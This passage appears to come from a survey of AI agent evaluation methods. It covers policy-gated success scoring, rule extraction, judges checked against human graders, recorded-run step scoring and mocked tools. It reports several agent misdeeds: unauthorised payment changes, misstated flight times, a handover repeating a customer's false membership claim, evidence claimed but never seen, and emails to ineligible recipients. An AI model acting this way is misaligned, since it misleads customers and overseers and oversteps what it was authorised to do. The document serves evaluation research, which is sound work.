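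Cao and colleagues found a similar case in a real run. A customer wanted a flight refund paid to a certificate, but the booking system rejected that payment method. Kimi-K2-Thinking switched to the customer's gift card without asking. It had also told the customer that a flight leaving at 11 p.m. would leave at 5 p.m. The run got full marks because the reference used the gift card too.

GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 each attempted every task in τ-bench's airline and retail sets four times, with GPT-4.1 simulating the customer. GPT-5 also judged the runs on the six checks, with access to the policy, the correct solution and the full transcript. The last column of the table is calculated from the two success rates.

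| Tasks | Model | Success rate | Gated success rate | pass^4 | Gated pass^4 | Corrupt share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | GPT-5 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 27% |
| Retail | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 56% |
| Retail | Mistral-Large-3 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.03 | 76% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 27% |
| Airline | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 38% |
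| Airline | Mistral-Large-3 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 78% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt. Gating also reversed one ranking. Mistral beat Kimi on retail tasks under the original scoring, but Kimi ranked higher when violations counted. GPT-5 stayed first in both domains.

GPT-5's lead is less certain because GPT-5 also judged the runs, and it might be more likely to accept its own reading of the policy. Cao and colleagues checked all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and confirmed 124 of them (95%). That check can reveal wrongly flagged runs, but favouritism would show up as missed violations in the runs that the judge cleared.

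GPT-5's lead over Kimi would disappear only if about half of GPT-5's cleared retail runs and a third of its cleared airline runs contained undetected violations. Self-preference also cannot explain why Kimi overtook Mistral, since neither model was the judge.

The gate treats all violations alike, which Cao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Almost half of Kimi's airline violations were inaccurate or incomplete statements about policy. In one, it told a customer that basic economy tickets cannot be modified, without mentioning that an upgrade is possible. One of GPT-5's violations could have cost the airline money. A customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member, and GPT-5 looked up the account, which showed a regular membership. It then handed the case to a human colleague with a summary that called the customer a Gold member. The run passed because the database had not changed.

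### Rules taken from the agent's instructions

The six checks are general, and the judge has to work out how they apply to each run. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that first turns the agent's instructions into a list of specific rules. For the airline tasks, AgentPex extracted 68 rules about what the agent may say and 36 about the order or combination of its actions. GPT-5 mini did both the extraction and the grading.

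Sharma and colleagues applied the tool to 424 τ²-Bench runs by three models. Of the 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect benchmark score, 48 (83%) contained at least one violation.

Much of that total may come from one formal rule. The instructions forbid the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same message, and Claude's runs broke this rule 449 times, out of 723 violations. A customer would hardly notice if the agent wrote "I'll cancel both bookings now" and cancelled them in the same message, instead of sending the text separately. The software around a model also affects how easily the model can produce such messages.

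Counting violations can therefore make a model look worse than one whose violations are more serious. o4-mini never broke the same rule, which GPT-4.1 broke 29 times, but it was the only model that skipped a required identity check before changing an account, and it did so seven times. A company would probably worry more about those seven cases than about Claude's 449 violations.

AgentPex scores each group of rules from 0 to 100 and takes a weighted average. It then caps the result at the lowest score in any critical group, so a serious failure lowers the total but doesn't always reduce it to zero. AgentPex can penalize one mistake twice, because the extraction may put the same instruction in two groups.

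The tool can't replace outcome scoring. Runs that failed the benchmark did score lower on the rules about what the agent may say, averaging 56.9 compared with 70.2 for successful runs. But even a cut-off of 65 identified only 48% of the failures. Many of the others may be database errors that are hard to see in the conversation.

SABench found violations in 4.1% of successful runs on unambiguous tasks, while Sharma and colleagues, using AgentPex, found them in 83%. The studies used different tasks and models, and they also defined violations differently. SABench counts only unauthorised changes, whereas AgentPex also counts overly friendly remarks, so a corrupt-success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which rules were checked.

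### Testing constraints instead of scripts

The main objection to grading the path is that an agent may find a good route the designer did not expect. For this reason, Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, a guide to testing coding agents, advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls on complex tasks. It recommends looser checks, such as a judge that decides whether the agent's steps solved the problem safely. Anthropic likewise warns that graders written in code can reject valid variations.

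Outcome graders can make the same mistake. Anthropic describes a τ²-Bench task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. The benchmark, which mostly grades the final database, scored the run as a failure.

The reply to the objection is that a grader can check the path without prescribing it. Instead of a script, the designer writes down the constraints that every acceptable run has to meet. For the refund, there could be four:

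- The agent reads the return policy before issuing the refund.
- The customer agrees to the amount and the card before the agent issues the refund.
- The agent issues exactly one refund.
- The refund goes to the card used for the order.

An agent can meet these constraints in many ways. The constraints omit the second order lookup because receipt R-52 already confirms the refund. Requiring that lookup would again make the agent follow part of the script.

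AgentPex sometimes penalizes an agent for skipping an optional step. In one run, a customer asked Claude to cancel two duplicate flight bookings, and it cancelled the right ones. AgentPex marked it down for not fetching the records again afterwards, a step from a plan that GPT-5 mini had predicted for the task. Checking again may be good practice, but skipping an optional check should not count as a policy violation.

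A case from Cao and colleagues shows the advantage of checking constraints rather than a single expected final state. A simulated customer with a family emergency asked to cancel a ticket that the agent could not cancel under the airline's policy. GPT-5 refused and offered a new booking instead. The customer accepted and ended the conversation in the same message, so GPT-5 never made the booking and the run passed. If it had made the booking, the run would have failed the database comparison, even though the policy allows new bookings. The run would still have met the task's written conditions, which only forbade cancelling or changing the old reservation.

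Constraints are only useful if different people would write roughly the same ones. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested this for agents that browse live websites. Each of its 220 tasks has a list of facts that the agent must see before answering. For a question about a protection plan, the list might include the plan's name, price, accident coverage and warranty terms, but not the pages where the agent should find them. Two people independently wrote lists for 50 of the tasks, and a third judged the two lists equivalent for 48. This is encouraging, but people may find it harder to agree on how an agent should treat a customer.

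### Who grades the trajectory

Code can check whether an agent met a constraint if the log contains all the necessary information. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) grades agents that answer questions about a simulated company's records. A configuration file defines which records each employee may see, when each record appeared and where the agent has to look before saying that something does not exist. Code compares the agent's recorded searches with these requirements. The final score is the combined score for the answer and the path, multiplied by (1 − v)², where v is the violation rate. A run with a 25% violation rate keeps 56% of its points, and one with a 50% rate keeps 25%, so the penalty is more gradual than a gate.

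In one of Flynt's examples, the agent had to say whether a wiki page existed. The page did exist, but the agent answered no without opening it. Kimi-K2.6 scored the answer 0.90 and ChatGPT-5.5 scored it 0.85. Kimi's evaluation also praised the agent for checking all the relevant activity. The scoring code gave the answer a score of 0 and the path a score of 0.273.

This comparison between code and judges is unfair because the two models saw only the question and the agent's written answer. Without the log or the correct answer, they could not know what the agent had opened. The answer was also wrong, as it was in Flynt's other two worked examples, so an ordinary outcome grader with the right answer would have failed it without looking at the path. The example does show that a judge cannot verify an agent's account of its own work from that account alone.

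Nam and colleagues gave their judge evidence from the agent's screenshots and got better results. The judge first extracts text and other visible details from the screenshots, then decides whether the required facts appeared on screen and whether they support the agent's answer. In one run, an agent attributed a claim about burnout to the medical site WebMD, but its searches had found only loosely related pages, and the claim never appeared on its screen.

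On the 70 English tasks, Gemini's browsing agent gave an apparently successful answer in 87% of its runs, but in only 56% did it also see the required evidence and make no unsupported claims. Adding these two requirements reversed the order of the next two agents, with Claude's success rate falling from 80% to 36% and GPT's from 70% to 51%.

A judge's accuracy depends heavily on the form in which it receives the evidence. Agreement with human graders was 89% to 97%, depending on the length of the run, when the judge worked from extracted evidence, but only 58% to 72% when the same judge model scored the same runs directly from screenshots. An accuracy figure therefore applies to a particular set-up, and changing the input can affect accuracy as much as changing the model.

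The next table lists the human checks in these studies.

| Study | Judge | What people reviewed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | GPT-5 | 150 random reports of violations | 134 confirmed (89%) |
| Cao and colleagues | GPT-5 | 131 successful airline runs flagged as corrupt | 124 confirmed (95%) |
| Sharma and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | 13 telecom evaluations that reported violations | 13 confirmed |
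| Nam and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-235B | 126 runs of all kinds | 91% agreement |
| Nam and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-235B | 27 Gemini runs flagged as successful without the required evidence | 25 confirmed (93%) |

Most of these checks only cover cases in which the judge reported a problem. They show that its reports are usually right, but a judge that missed half of all violations could get the same results. To estimate how often a judge passes a bad run, people also have to review runs that it accepted. The 126 runs in the fourth row include some accepted runs, but the 91% figure does not separate wrongly accepted runs from wrongly rejected ones.

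Human grading is still the standard for evaluating judges, but it is slow and expensive. AgentPex takes a little over two minutes and costs about two cents per run. A practical compromise is to have code and a judge grade every run and have people read a random sample, including runs that passed.

Reading the logs can also expose faults in the test itself. The judge flagged Mistral in 14 airline runs for not doing what it had said it would do or what the customer had agreed to. Cao and colleagues read those runs and found that in four of them, the simulated customer had ended the conversation before Mistral could act.

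## Scoring single steps against a recorded run

Scoring a whole trajectory requires a complete run, which usually needs a working environment and, in customer service, a simulated customer, who may end the conversation too early. Many tests of agents that operate websites and phones avoid needing either by using the steps of a recorded run.

### The procedure

At each step, the evaluator compares the agent's proposed action with the recorded one but does not execute it. Whatever the agent proposed, it then receives the recorded history for the next step, so a mistake at one step cannot affect the next. For example, if the agent tries to open the wrong order, the history it sees at the next step still shows the right order being opened.

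Mind2Web, an early benchmark of this kind, has over 2,000 tasks on 137 websites, which the agent sees as saved pages. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024) explains that a step is correct only if the agent picks both the right element of the page, such as a button, and the right operation, such as clicking or typing particular text.

AndroidControl does the same for phones, with 15,283 recorded tasks in 833 apps. *UItron* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on an agent from the Chinese company Meituan, describes its two settings. In AndroidControl-Low, the agent gets a description of each step's action. In AndroidControl-High, it gets only the overall goal and has to work out each action itself.

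API-Bank and ToolTalk apply the procedure to conversations. API-Bank supplies the recorded dialogue up to a tool call and checks the call the model writes. ToolTalk restores the recording less often. The model can make several calls and read their results before it answers the user, and the evaluator returns to the recorded conversation only at the user's next message.

The comparison needs a rule for each type of action. *OpenCUA* (2025) describes the rules of AgentNetBench, a set of 100 recorded desktop tasks. A click has to land inside a box drawn around the target. Typed text may differ slightly from the recorded text, but a keyboard shortcut has to match exactly. The agent also has to declare the task finished at exactly the right step.

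### Step success and offline task success

Step success is the share of steps at which the agent's action matches the recorded one. Offline task success is the share of tasks in which every step matches.

Evaluators can average step success in two ways. Suppose an agent matches both steps of a two-step task and five of the ten steps of a longer one. Averaging within each task first gives (100% + 50%) / 2 = 75%. Pooling all the steps gives 7/12, or 58%. Sager and colleagues call these macro and micro averaging. They find that most studies of computer-use agents follow Mind2Web in using the macro average, which gives a step in a short task more weight than a step in a long one.

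Both measures score agreement with the recorded run, not the probability that the agent would complete the task. Suppose one agent starts the refund task by opening order 181 instead of order 118, and another starts by reading the return policy. Both miss the recorded action at step 0. The evaluator then shows them the correct lookup, and both match the remaining five steps. Each gets a step success of 5/6, or 83%, and is marked as failing the task. If they had continued from their own first actions, the first agent might have refunded the wrong order, while the second would have given the customer the correct $40 refund.

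Sager and colleagues call offline task success a lower bound on real success, because it gives no credit for other valid routes. They are usually right, since an agent that matches every recorded action should pass through the same screens in the live app and finish the task. This assumes that the app behaves as it did during the recording, and that the agent makes the same choices when the history contains its own reasoning. A pop-up or a redesigned page can break the first assumption. Step success is neither a lower nor an upper bound on real success.

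### From step accuracy to task success

If an agent is right at 90% of steps, how often it completes a ten-step task depends on what happens after an error.

| Assumption | Calculation | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent, and any error ruins the task | 0.9¹⁰ | 35% |
| The agent recovers from half of its errors | 0.95¹⁰ | 60% |
| Half of the tasks are easy (100% step accuracy) and half are hard (80%) | (1 + 0.8¹⁰) / 2 | 55% |
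| Flaws in the agent's own history lower its accuracy to 80% after step five | 0.9⁵ × 0.8⁵ | 19% |

The last row is about flaws that the comparison doesn't detect, because an error that has already ruined the task can't do any further damage. For example, an agent might look up the right order but misread the delivery date in its reasoning. The lookup matches the recording, and the next prefix leaves out the misreading. In a real run, the misreading would stay in the history and could make the agent refuse a valid refund. The 90% measured on recorded histories would then be too high for the agent's own histories.

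Treating steps as independent predicts offline task scores surprisingly well. Zeng and colleagues tested five models on 109 tasks in Chinese phone apps, averaging five steps each. The third column below shows each step success rate raised to the fifth power.

| Model | Step success | Prediction for five steps | Offline task success | Online task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-7B | 75.1% | 23.9% | 22.4% | Not reported |
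| UI-TARS-72B | 80.5% | 33.8% | 32.8% | Not reported |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 77.4% | 27.8% | 29.3% | 38.9% |
| UItron-7B | 82.7% | 38.7% | 40.5% | 44.4% |
| UItron-72B | 84.1% | 42.1% | 47.4% | 54.1% |

Most predictions are within two points of the offline result, partly because the evaluator removes every error before the next step. The online results, from runs in working apps, are higher.

### Ross and Bagnell's bound

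There is a theoretical result about how much damage errors can do once nobody removes them. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, studied a program that learns to copy an expert. A run lasts T steps, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. On the states that the expert visits, the learner chooses a different action from the expert with an average probability of ε. If J is the expected total cost of a run, then:

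J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

Over T steps on the expert's path, the expected number of departures is Tε. After a departure, the learner may be in a state that the expert never visits, and ε doesn't measure how it behaves there. In the worst case, it incurs the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, for a total of at most T. Multiplying Tε by T gives T²ε.

For a run of 100 steps with an error rate of 0.1%, the bound allows an extra cost of 10. If each error affected only its own step, the extra cost would be at most 0.1. Ross and Bagnell construct an example in which the cost does grow with the square of T.

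Recorded-history scoring measures this ε only roughly, with the recorded run as the expert, because it also counts valid alternatives as errors. In the ten-step example, with ε = 0.1, the bound is 10² × 0.1 = 10, which is the highest cost a ten-step run can have, so the theorem guarantees nothing. It doesn't predict failure either, since it only covers the worst case.

The bound is tighter if the error rate is measured on the states that the learner itself reaches. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) shows that the extra cost is then at most uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If mistakes are easy to correct, the extra cost grows in proportion to the length of the run. Evaluators cannot determine the error rate on the agent's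 own states or u from a recorded prefix.

### When live runs go better than the recording suggests

Sager and colleagues cite SeeAct, a web agent whose success rate was 12% offline and 36% online. In the SeeAct paper, Zheng and colleagues ran the agent on Mind2Web's saved pages and on live websites. They attribute the difference to the many tasks that have several workable plans. They also chose not to focus on offline task success, because it leaves the model no room to explore or correct itself.

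The paper's best-known result, that GPT-4V completed 51.1% of tasks on live websites, comes from separate runs in which people read the model's description of each action and selected the matching page element.

Zeng and colleagues also found higher scores online, which they attribute to the agent's freedom to go back and correct a wrong step. But for the online tests they used a version of UItron with additional reinforcement learning, which weakens the comparison because UItron's offline and online scores come from different models. Only UI-TARS-1.5-7B is clearly the same model in both tests, and its score rose from 29.3% offline to 38.9% online.

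Even for that model, the online and offline scores cover different tasks, because Zeng and colleagues dropped 23 of the 109 tasks online due to problems such as failed logins. If the model had failed all 23 offline, its offline score on the other 86 would rise to about 37%. GPT-4o judged the online runs, and it may have been more lenient than an exact comparison with a recording.

### When a good offline score means little

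Conversely, an agent can do well on recorded histories and badly on its own. *UI-S1* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared offline step success on AndroidControl-High with success on AndroidWorld, where agents carry out tasks in working Android apps. A straight-line fit on the AndroidControl-High scores accounted for 47% of the variation in the AndroidWorld scores (R² = 0.470).

The offline score can be misleading. AgentCPM-GUI-8B has a step success of 69.2%, slightly higher than the 68.2% of UI-S1-7B, the model that Lu, Ye and colleagues trained. But AgentCPM-GUI-8B completed only 16.4% of the tasks on AndroidWorld, compared with 34.0% for UI-S1-7B.

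A training experiment in the same paper suggests one reason. Reinforcement learning on recorded histories raised the step success of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 52.7% to 59.0%, but its AndroidWorld score only rose from 14.9% to 15.7%, about one extra task out of 116. This shows that a model can get better at continuing other people's runs without getting much better at completing its own. When the model trained with its own earlier outputs in the history, step success reached 66.8% and the AndroidWorld score reached 30.4%. That second method also rewarded actions for their effect on later steps, so the gains can't be attributed to the history alone.

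*OpenCUA* reports more encouraging evidence. When agents are limited to 15 steps online, step success on AgentNetBench rises with online task success in a power-law relation. The paper's explanation is that a tight limit leaves little time to recover from mistakes, so getting each step right the first time matters more. Independent errors would also produce a power law, since an agent that gets each step right with probability p completes an n-step task with probability pⁿ. The result is a reason to trust step scores more when agents have few chances to correct themselves.

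### Accepting more than one route

One way to repair recorded-history scoring is to accept more than one action at a step. AgentNetBench includes several valid actions for each step, listed by hand. In the refund task, the scorer could accept either the order lookup or the policy lookup at step 0.

This removes the unfair penalty at that step, but the next prefix still comes from the original recording. An agent that has just chosen to read the policy therefore sees a history in which it looked up the order instead. If the two choices lead to different screens, the recording no longer fits what the agent did.

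A graph of several recorded runs solves this. Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use one in *ElderBench*, which tests phone agents on requests from older adults. It works as follows:

1. People carry out the same task on real phones in several valid ways. The software records each screenshot, the structure of the screen and the action taken.
2. A program looks for screens that show the same state, using features such as the app, the visible text and the layout. It merges them into one node of the graph.
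3. Each recorded action becomes an arrow from one node to the next.
4. The agent starts at the first node. If its action matches any outgoing arrow, it moves to the node at the other end. A click can be up to 50 pixels off, and typed text can vary slightly.
5. The agent succeeds if it reaches the final node and declares the task finished.

For the refund, the graph would have one arrow from the start to the order page and another from the start to the return policy. An agent could open either one first and would then see the page it chose. In the original procedure, the agent's choice does not affect which screen comes next.

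The agent still can't take a route that nobody recorded. If it opens the wrong order, it can go back only when a recorded run includes the same mistake and the way back. Merging screens is also risky, because two screens can look the same but have different underlying states. For example, a refund form looks the same whether or not the customer has agreed, so merging those two states could let an agent skip the confirmation.

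It is unknown whether the graph makes scores more accurate. Zhan and colleagues scored 119 tasks on graphs and ran 130 others in live apps. GUI-Owl-1.5 succeeded on 68.5% of the live tasks and 20.2% of the graph tasks. UI-Venus-1.5 succeeded on fewer of the live tasks (50.8%) but more of the graph tasks (31.1%). Zhan and colleagues suggest that scores are lower on the graphs partly because agents have to follow a recorded arrow. They also warn that the two sets cover different tasks and apps. The graph set includes payments and ride-hailing, which they couldn't safely or reliably test live. Checking the graphs would require scoring the same agents on the same tasks both ways.

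### Keeping the agent's own history

Even on the recorded route, the prefix usually lacks the agent's own reasoning. In a real run, an agent that noted "delivered 12 days ago, so a refund is allowed" at step 1 would still have that note at step 3. With a recorded prefix, it has to work out at step 3 whether a refund is allowed.

Off-policy history can distort a score in either direction. It can make a step harder by removing the agent's useful notes, or easier by removing its earlier confusion. Semi-online scoring reduces this distortion by keeping the agent's own outputs until they diverge from the recording.

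Lu, Ye and colleagues call their version Semi-Online Performance, or SOP. The evaluator shows the first recorded screen and asks for an action. If it matches, the evaluator adds the agent's own action and reasoning to the history and shows the next recorded screen. The run ends at the first mismatch. If the agent completes sᵢ of the tᵢ steps of task i before that, the scores over N tasks are:

progress = (1/N) Σᵢ sᵢ/tᵢ

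task success = share of tasks with sᵢ = tᵢ

The combined SOP score is the average of the two. An agent that matches the first three of the six refund steps and then deviates scores 0.5 for progress on that task and 0 for task success.

SOP changes the history but still accepts only one route. An agent that reads the policy before looking up the order gets a progress score of 0 because the run ends immediately, whereas it would have scored 5/6 under the original procedure. SOP also gives the agent no chance to recover, which may be why the absolute scores are low. UI-S1-7B completed 16.3% of the SOP tasks, less than half its success rate on AndroidWorld, although the tasks are different.

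SOEval, from *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, continues after the agent's action fails to match the recorded one. It adds the agent's own action and reasoning to the history if the action matches, and the recorded step otherwise. The agent is therefore tested on every step of the task, as in the original procedure, while keeping as much of its own history as possible.

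| Method | History after a match | After a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Original procedure | Recorded step | Continue with the recorded step |
| SOP | Agent's own action and reasoning | End the run |
| SOEval | Agent's own action and reasoning | Continue with the recorded step |

SOEval raised the average step success of eight models by 0.05 to 3.7 percentage points. The tasks and the accepted actions were unchanged, so the recorded histories had made the test slightly harder for those models. In another experiment, GUI-Owl-7B did better when the history contained more of its own correct steps, and recent steps helped more than early ones.

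The agent's own history helped most at steps where the agent had often gone wrong, typically late in a complicated task that required it to remember earlier details. At steps where the agent was already reliable, the history sometimes distracted it.

These results apply only to histories made of correct steps. Both methods keep the agent's visible errors out of the history, either by ending the run or by replacing the wrong step, so neither can test whether an agent notices that it has opened the wrong order and goes back.

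### How strong are the correlations?

Lu, Ye and colleagues report that SOP predicts AndroidWorld success with an R² of 0.934, about twice the 0.470 for AndroidControl-High. The 0.934 depends on the choice of models, so it does not by itself show that SOP is a very good substitute for live runs.

Their tables contain all three scores for nine models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. These are OS-Genesis-7B, OS-Atlas-7B, AgentCPM-GUI-8B, UI-TARS-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and four versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that Lu, Ye and colleagues trained, including UI-S1-7B. Across these nine, the R² with AndroidWorld is about 0.71 for the combined SOP score and 0.50 for AndroidControl-High. The published 0.934 must therefore come from a different selection of models.

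Without OS-Genesis-7B, the R² for SOP rises from 0.71 to 0.89, while the R² for AndroidControl-High stays at about 0.49. SOP is the better predictor in both cases, but its R² is not precise, since excluding one model changes it so much. Scores also depend on the prompt. In the same table, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 22.0% on AndroidWorld with one prompt and 14.9% with another.

Two of the three models with the highest SOP scores were trained with a procedure very similar to SOP, on recorded tasks from the same collection. They also did well on AndroidWorld, so the training clearly helped, but the correlation may be lower among models without such training.

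For SOEval, the correlation with AndroidWorld rests on six models:

| Model | AndroidWorld success | Step success, recorded history | Step success, SOEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct | 13.0% | 56.7% | 55.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 47.6% | 60.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 52.0% | 54.5% | 57.7% |
| UI-Venus-Navi-72B | 65.9% | 74.1% | 76.2% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 66.4% | 65.5% | 67.4% |
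| GUI-Owl-32B | 67.0% | 71.0% | 71.7% |

The R² is 0.62 for SOEval and 0.48 for the original procedure. SOEval's advantage depends on including Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, by far the weakest model on AndroidWorld. Without it, the R² is 0.65 for SOEval and 0.67 for the original procedure.

Both step-level methods also rank the two smaller Qwen3 models in the wrong order. Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before acting, scores lower than Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct under both methods but beats it on AndroidWorld. Further tests in the same paper suggest a possible reason. Reasoning made models try a wider range of actions, which lowered their chance of matching the recorded action on the first attempt. Reasoning helped when the models had eight attempts, and a live environment often lets an agent try again too.

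The paper presents SOEval as an approximation of live evaluation, not a replacement for it, and the evidence supports that description. Keeping an agent's own history is a sensible correction, but its measured effect is small, and nine or six models are too few to show that SOEval can rank new agents reliably.

### Where single-step scores are useful

Single-step scoring is a good way to find which part of a decision goes wrong. Zheng and colleagues separated describing the next action from finding the right element on the page. GPT-4V succeeded on 62% to 65% of steps when people found the element for it, and the best automatic method scored 20 to 30 points lower. The step scores showed that locating buttons and fields was a major weakness, whereas a failed run on a live website would have shown only that the agent didn't finish.

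The method also gives a lot of information for little money. AgentNetBench's 100 tasks average nearly 18 steps each, so one pass gives well over a thousand graded decisions instead of 100 results. Steps from the same task are related, so they aren't equivalent to a thousand separate tasks, but they are enough to show quickly if a new version of a model has become worse at scrolling or typing. The saved screens stay the same between tests, whereas live websites change.

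A recorded prefix also makes it easier to test rare or dangerous decisions. In complete runs, many agents might never reach the moment when a customer refuses to confirm a refund. An evaluator can write that refusal into the history so that every agent faces the same decision, then check, without moving any money, that the next action isn't the refund call. The test should accept any safe reply rather than only the recorded sentence.

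Sager and colleagues point out that one error in a long task barely changes the step score but can have serious consequences. An agent that gets 99 out of 100 steps right has a step success of 99%, even if the other step sends a refund to the wrong person. A company that wants to know how many customers will get the right refund needs complete runs. For studies that use recorded datasets, Sager and colleagues recommend reporting online task success alongside step success where possible.

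## How mocked intermediate actions distort later steps

Running an agent through a whole task requires working tools, but many evaluators mock the tools instead of using a live system or a sandbox. Mocked tools return prepared results that may not fit what the agent did, and the agent bases its later actions on those results.

### Kinds of mock

| Kind of mock | What the agent receives | Example in the refund task |
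|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | The same result for every call to a tool | The refund tool always returns "refunded $40" |
| Scripted sequence | Prepared results in a set order | The first order lookup returns "delivered", the second "refunded" |
| Recorded pair | The result that the real tool once gave to the same request | A lookup of order 118 returns what the shop's system returned last month |
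| Query matching | The prepared result that fits the request | "118" and "order no. 118" return the same record |
| Prefilled transcript | A history that includes actions the agent never took | The agent starts after "its" refund call and writes the closing report |

*ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026), a study of how agents choose between similar tools, uses at most one fixed reply for each combination of task and tool. If there is none, the agent gets an error. In one task, the user wants to move a dentist's appointment to 4 p.m. The mocked calendar search returns the appointment's identifier, which the agent needs to update it.

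A scripted sequence of responses can show the order as "delivered" before the refund and "refunded" afterwards, but only if the agent makes its calls when the designer expected. An agent that looks up the order twice before refunding it would see "refunded" on the second lookup.

Developers often call a file of recorded requests and replies a cassette. *Eval Passed, With All Tools Mocked*, an opinion piece for software teams on tianpan.co, recommends recording a cassette from a real interaction once and replaying it as long as the agent makes the same calls with the same arguments. If the calls differ, the test fails and a person decides whether to record a new one.

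Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, use query matching in OASIS, a safety benchmark with 435 tasks and 53 general tools, such as web search and a command line. They generated a set of outputs for each task and edited them by hand. During a run, the software loads the set for that task and selects an output based on the agent's input. Ma and colleagues describe the environment as stateful because it keeps the output of one call for use in later ones. But because the outputs are prepared in advance, they can only reflect actions that someone foresaw.

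Like the recorded prefixes in single-step scoring, a prefilled transcript supplies the agent's earlier actions, but the evaluator can invent these actions and may include bad behavior. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes safety tests in which the transcript shows the model starting a seriously harmful course of action, and the evaluator checks whether the model continues.

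### Why evaluators use mocks

Evaluators mock actions partly for safety. Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, tested support agents with 281 tools from the catalogue of Dialpad, a communications company. They avoided live tools because these limit the number of requests, often have no separate test environment and could change real customers' data. *ClawsBench* also avoids live services because an agent's errors there may be irreversible.

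Mocks also make tests repeatable. In *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) wanted to compare real and simulated web services but couldn't reuse an existing benchmark's queries because many of the services those queries needed were no longer available.

The third reason is cost and time. According to a post on tianpan.co, tests with real tools cost 10 to 50 times as much as tests with mocks, and a set of 200 cases that takes 90 seconds with mocks can take 40 minutes with real tools. The post gives no data for these figures, but real tools are clearly slower and need test accounts, which someone has to maintain.

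*ClawEnvKit* (2026) argues that mock services are good enough because they have the same addresses, parameters and response formats as the real ones, and the skills an agent needs depend on this interface rather than on the code behind it. By this argument, an agent that sends a valid request to a mocked Gmail shows the same ability as one that sends it to the real Gmail.

A mocked response is convincing for a single call. In a longer run, the agent also has to deal with the effects of its earlier calls, and two services with the same interface can handle those effects differently.

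### Wrong actions that pass

Suppose the agent refunds order 181 instead of order 118. The mocked refund tool still returns "refunded $40", and the agent tells the customer that the money is on its way. A grader that reads only the closing message passes the run. The real shop might have rejected the request or sent the money to someone else.

Mocks can also accept badly formed requests. In an example from tianpan.co, the model sends a user number as text although the tool requires an integer. The real service would return an error, but a loosely written mock lets the agent continue.

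The evaluator can catch such mistakes by grading the arguments of each call as well as the reply. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, did this with an agent that emailed clients of a fictional Hong Kong asset manager. The email tool logged each message and returned "success" without sending it. The instructions did not say who was eligible for the mailing, and a simulated manager kept asking for more recipients. In 13 of 15 runs, the agent wrote to ineligible people, addressing up to 220 recipients when only 14 were eligible. These errors were visible in the log, but a grader that saw only the tool's replies would have missed them.

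Checking the arguments still doesn't give the agent realistic feedback. If the shop had rejected the refund for order 181, the agent might have noticed its mistake and found the right order. The fixed reply removes that chance, so the evaluator can't tell whether the agent would have recovered.

### Correct actions that fail

Suppose the agent refunds order 118 correctly, gets a receipt, and looks up the order again. The mocked lookup still returns "delivered" and shows no refund. The agent might trust the receipt or ask a colleague, but it might also conclude that the refund failed and issue another one.

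The evaluator would then record a double refund, a serious error that the agent might never have made in a working shop. An agent that never checks its work would pass, so a mock like this can lead the evaluator to rank a careless agent above a careful one.

Laskar and colleagues rejected static replies for a similar reason. The right result in a support workflow often depends on what has already happened, so they had a language model write the replies instead.

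An agent acting correctly can also fail because the test designer didn't prepare a reply for one of its calls. For example, it may look up the customer's profile to confirm the card before issuing a refund. If the designer expected only the order lookup, the profile tool returns an error, and the agent may stop without issuing the refund.

In the dentist task from *ToolChoiceConfusion*, a sensible agent might check that 4 p.m. is free before moving the appointment. The benchmark treats the availability tool as a distractor, and the agent would get an error from calling it if the tool had no prepared output.

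Looser matching between requests and replies leaves fewer valid requests unanswered but makes wrong actions more likely to pass. If the software ignores small differences in the request, it can treat "118" and "order no. 118" as the same order, but it might also return order 118 to an agent that requested 181. Evaluators should at least count runs that hit a missing reply separately from runs in which the agent made a mistake. Cassettes make this easier because the test stops at the first call that differs from the recording.

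### Errors that never happen

Mocked replies usually arrive at once and report success, whereas real tools sometimes time out, limit requests or complete only part of a job. If a refund call times out, the agent doesn't know whether the refund went through, so it should check the order before trying again. A mock that always returns "refunded $40" can't test whether the agent makes this check.

*AgentCE-Bench* (2026) measured the effect of failed tool calls by rejecting some at random. Rejecting 10% of them noticeably lowered scores at every task length and level of difficulty, and rejecting 30% lowered them further. An agent tested with tools that never fail is therefore likely to score higher than it would with unreliable ones.

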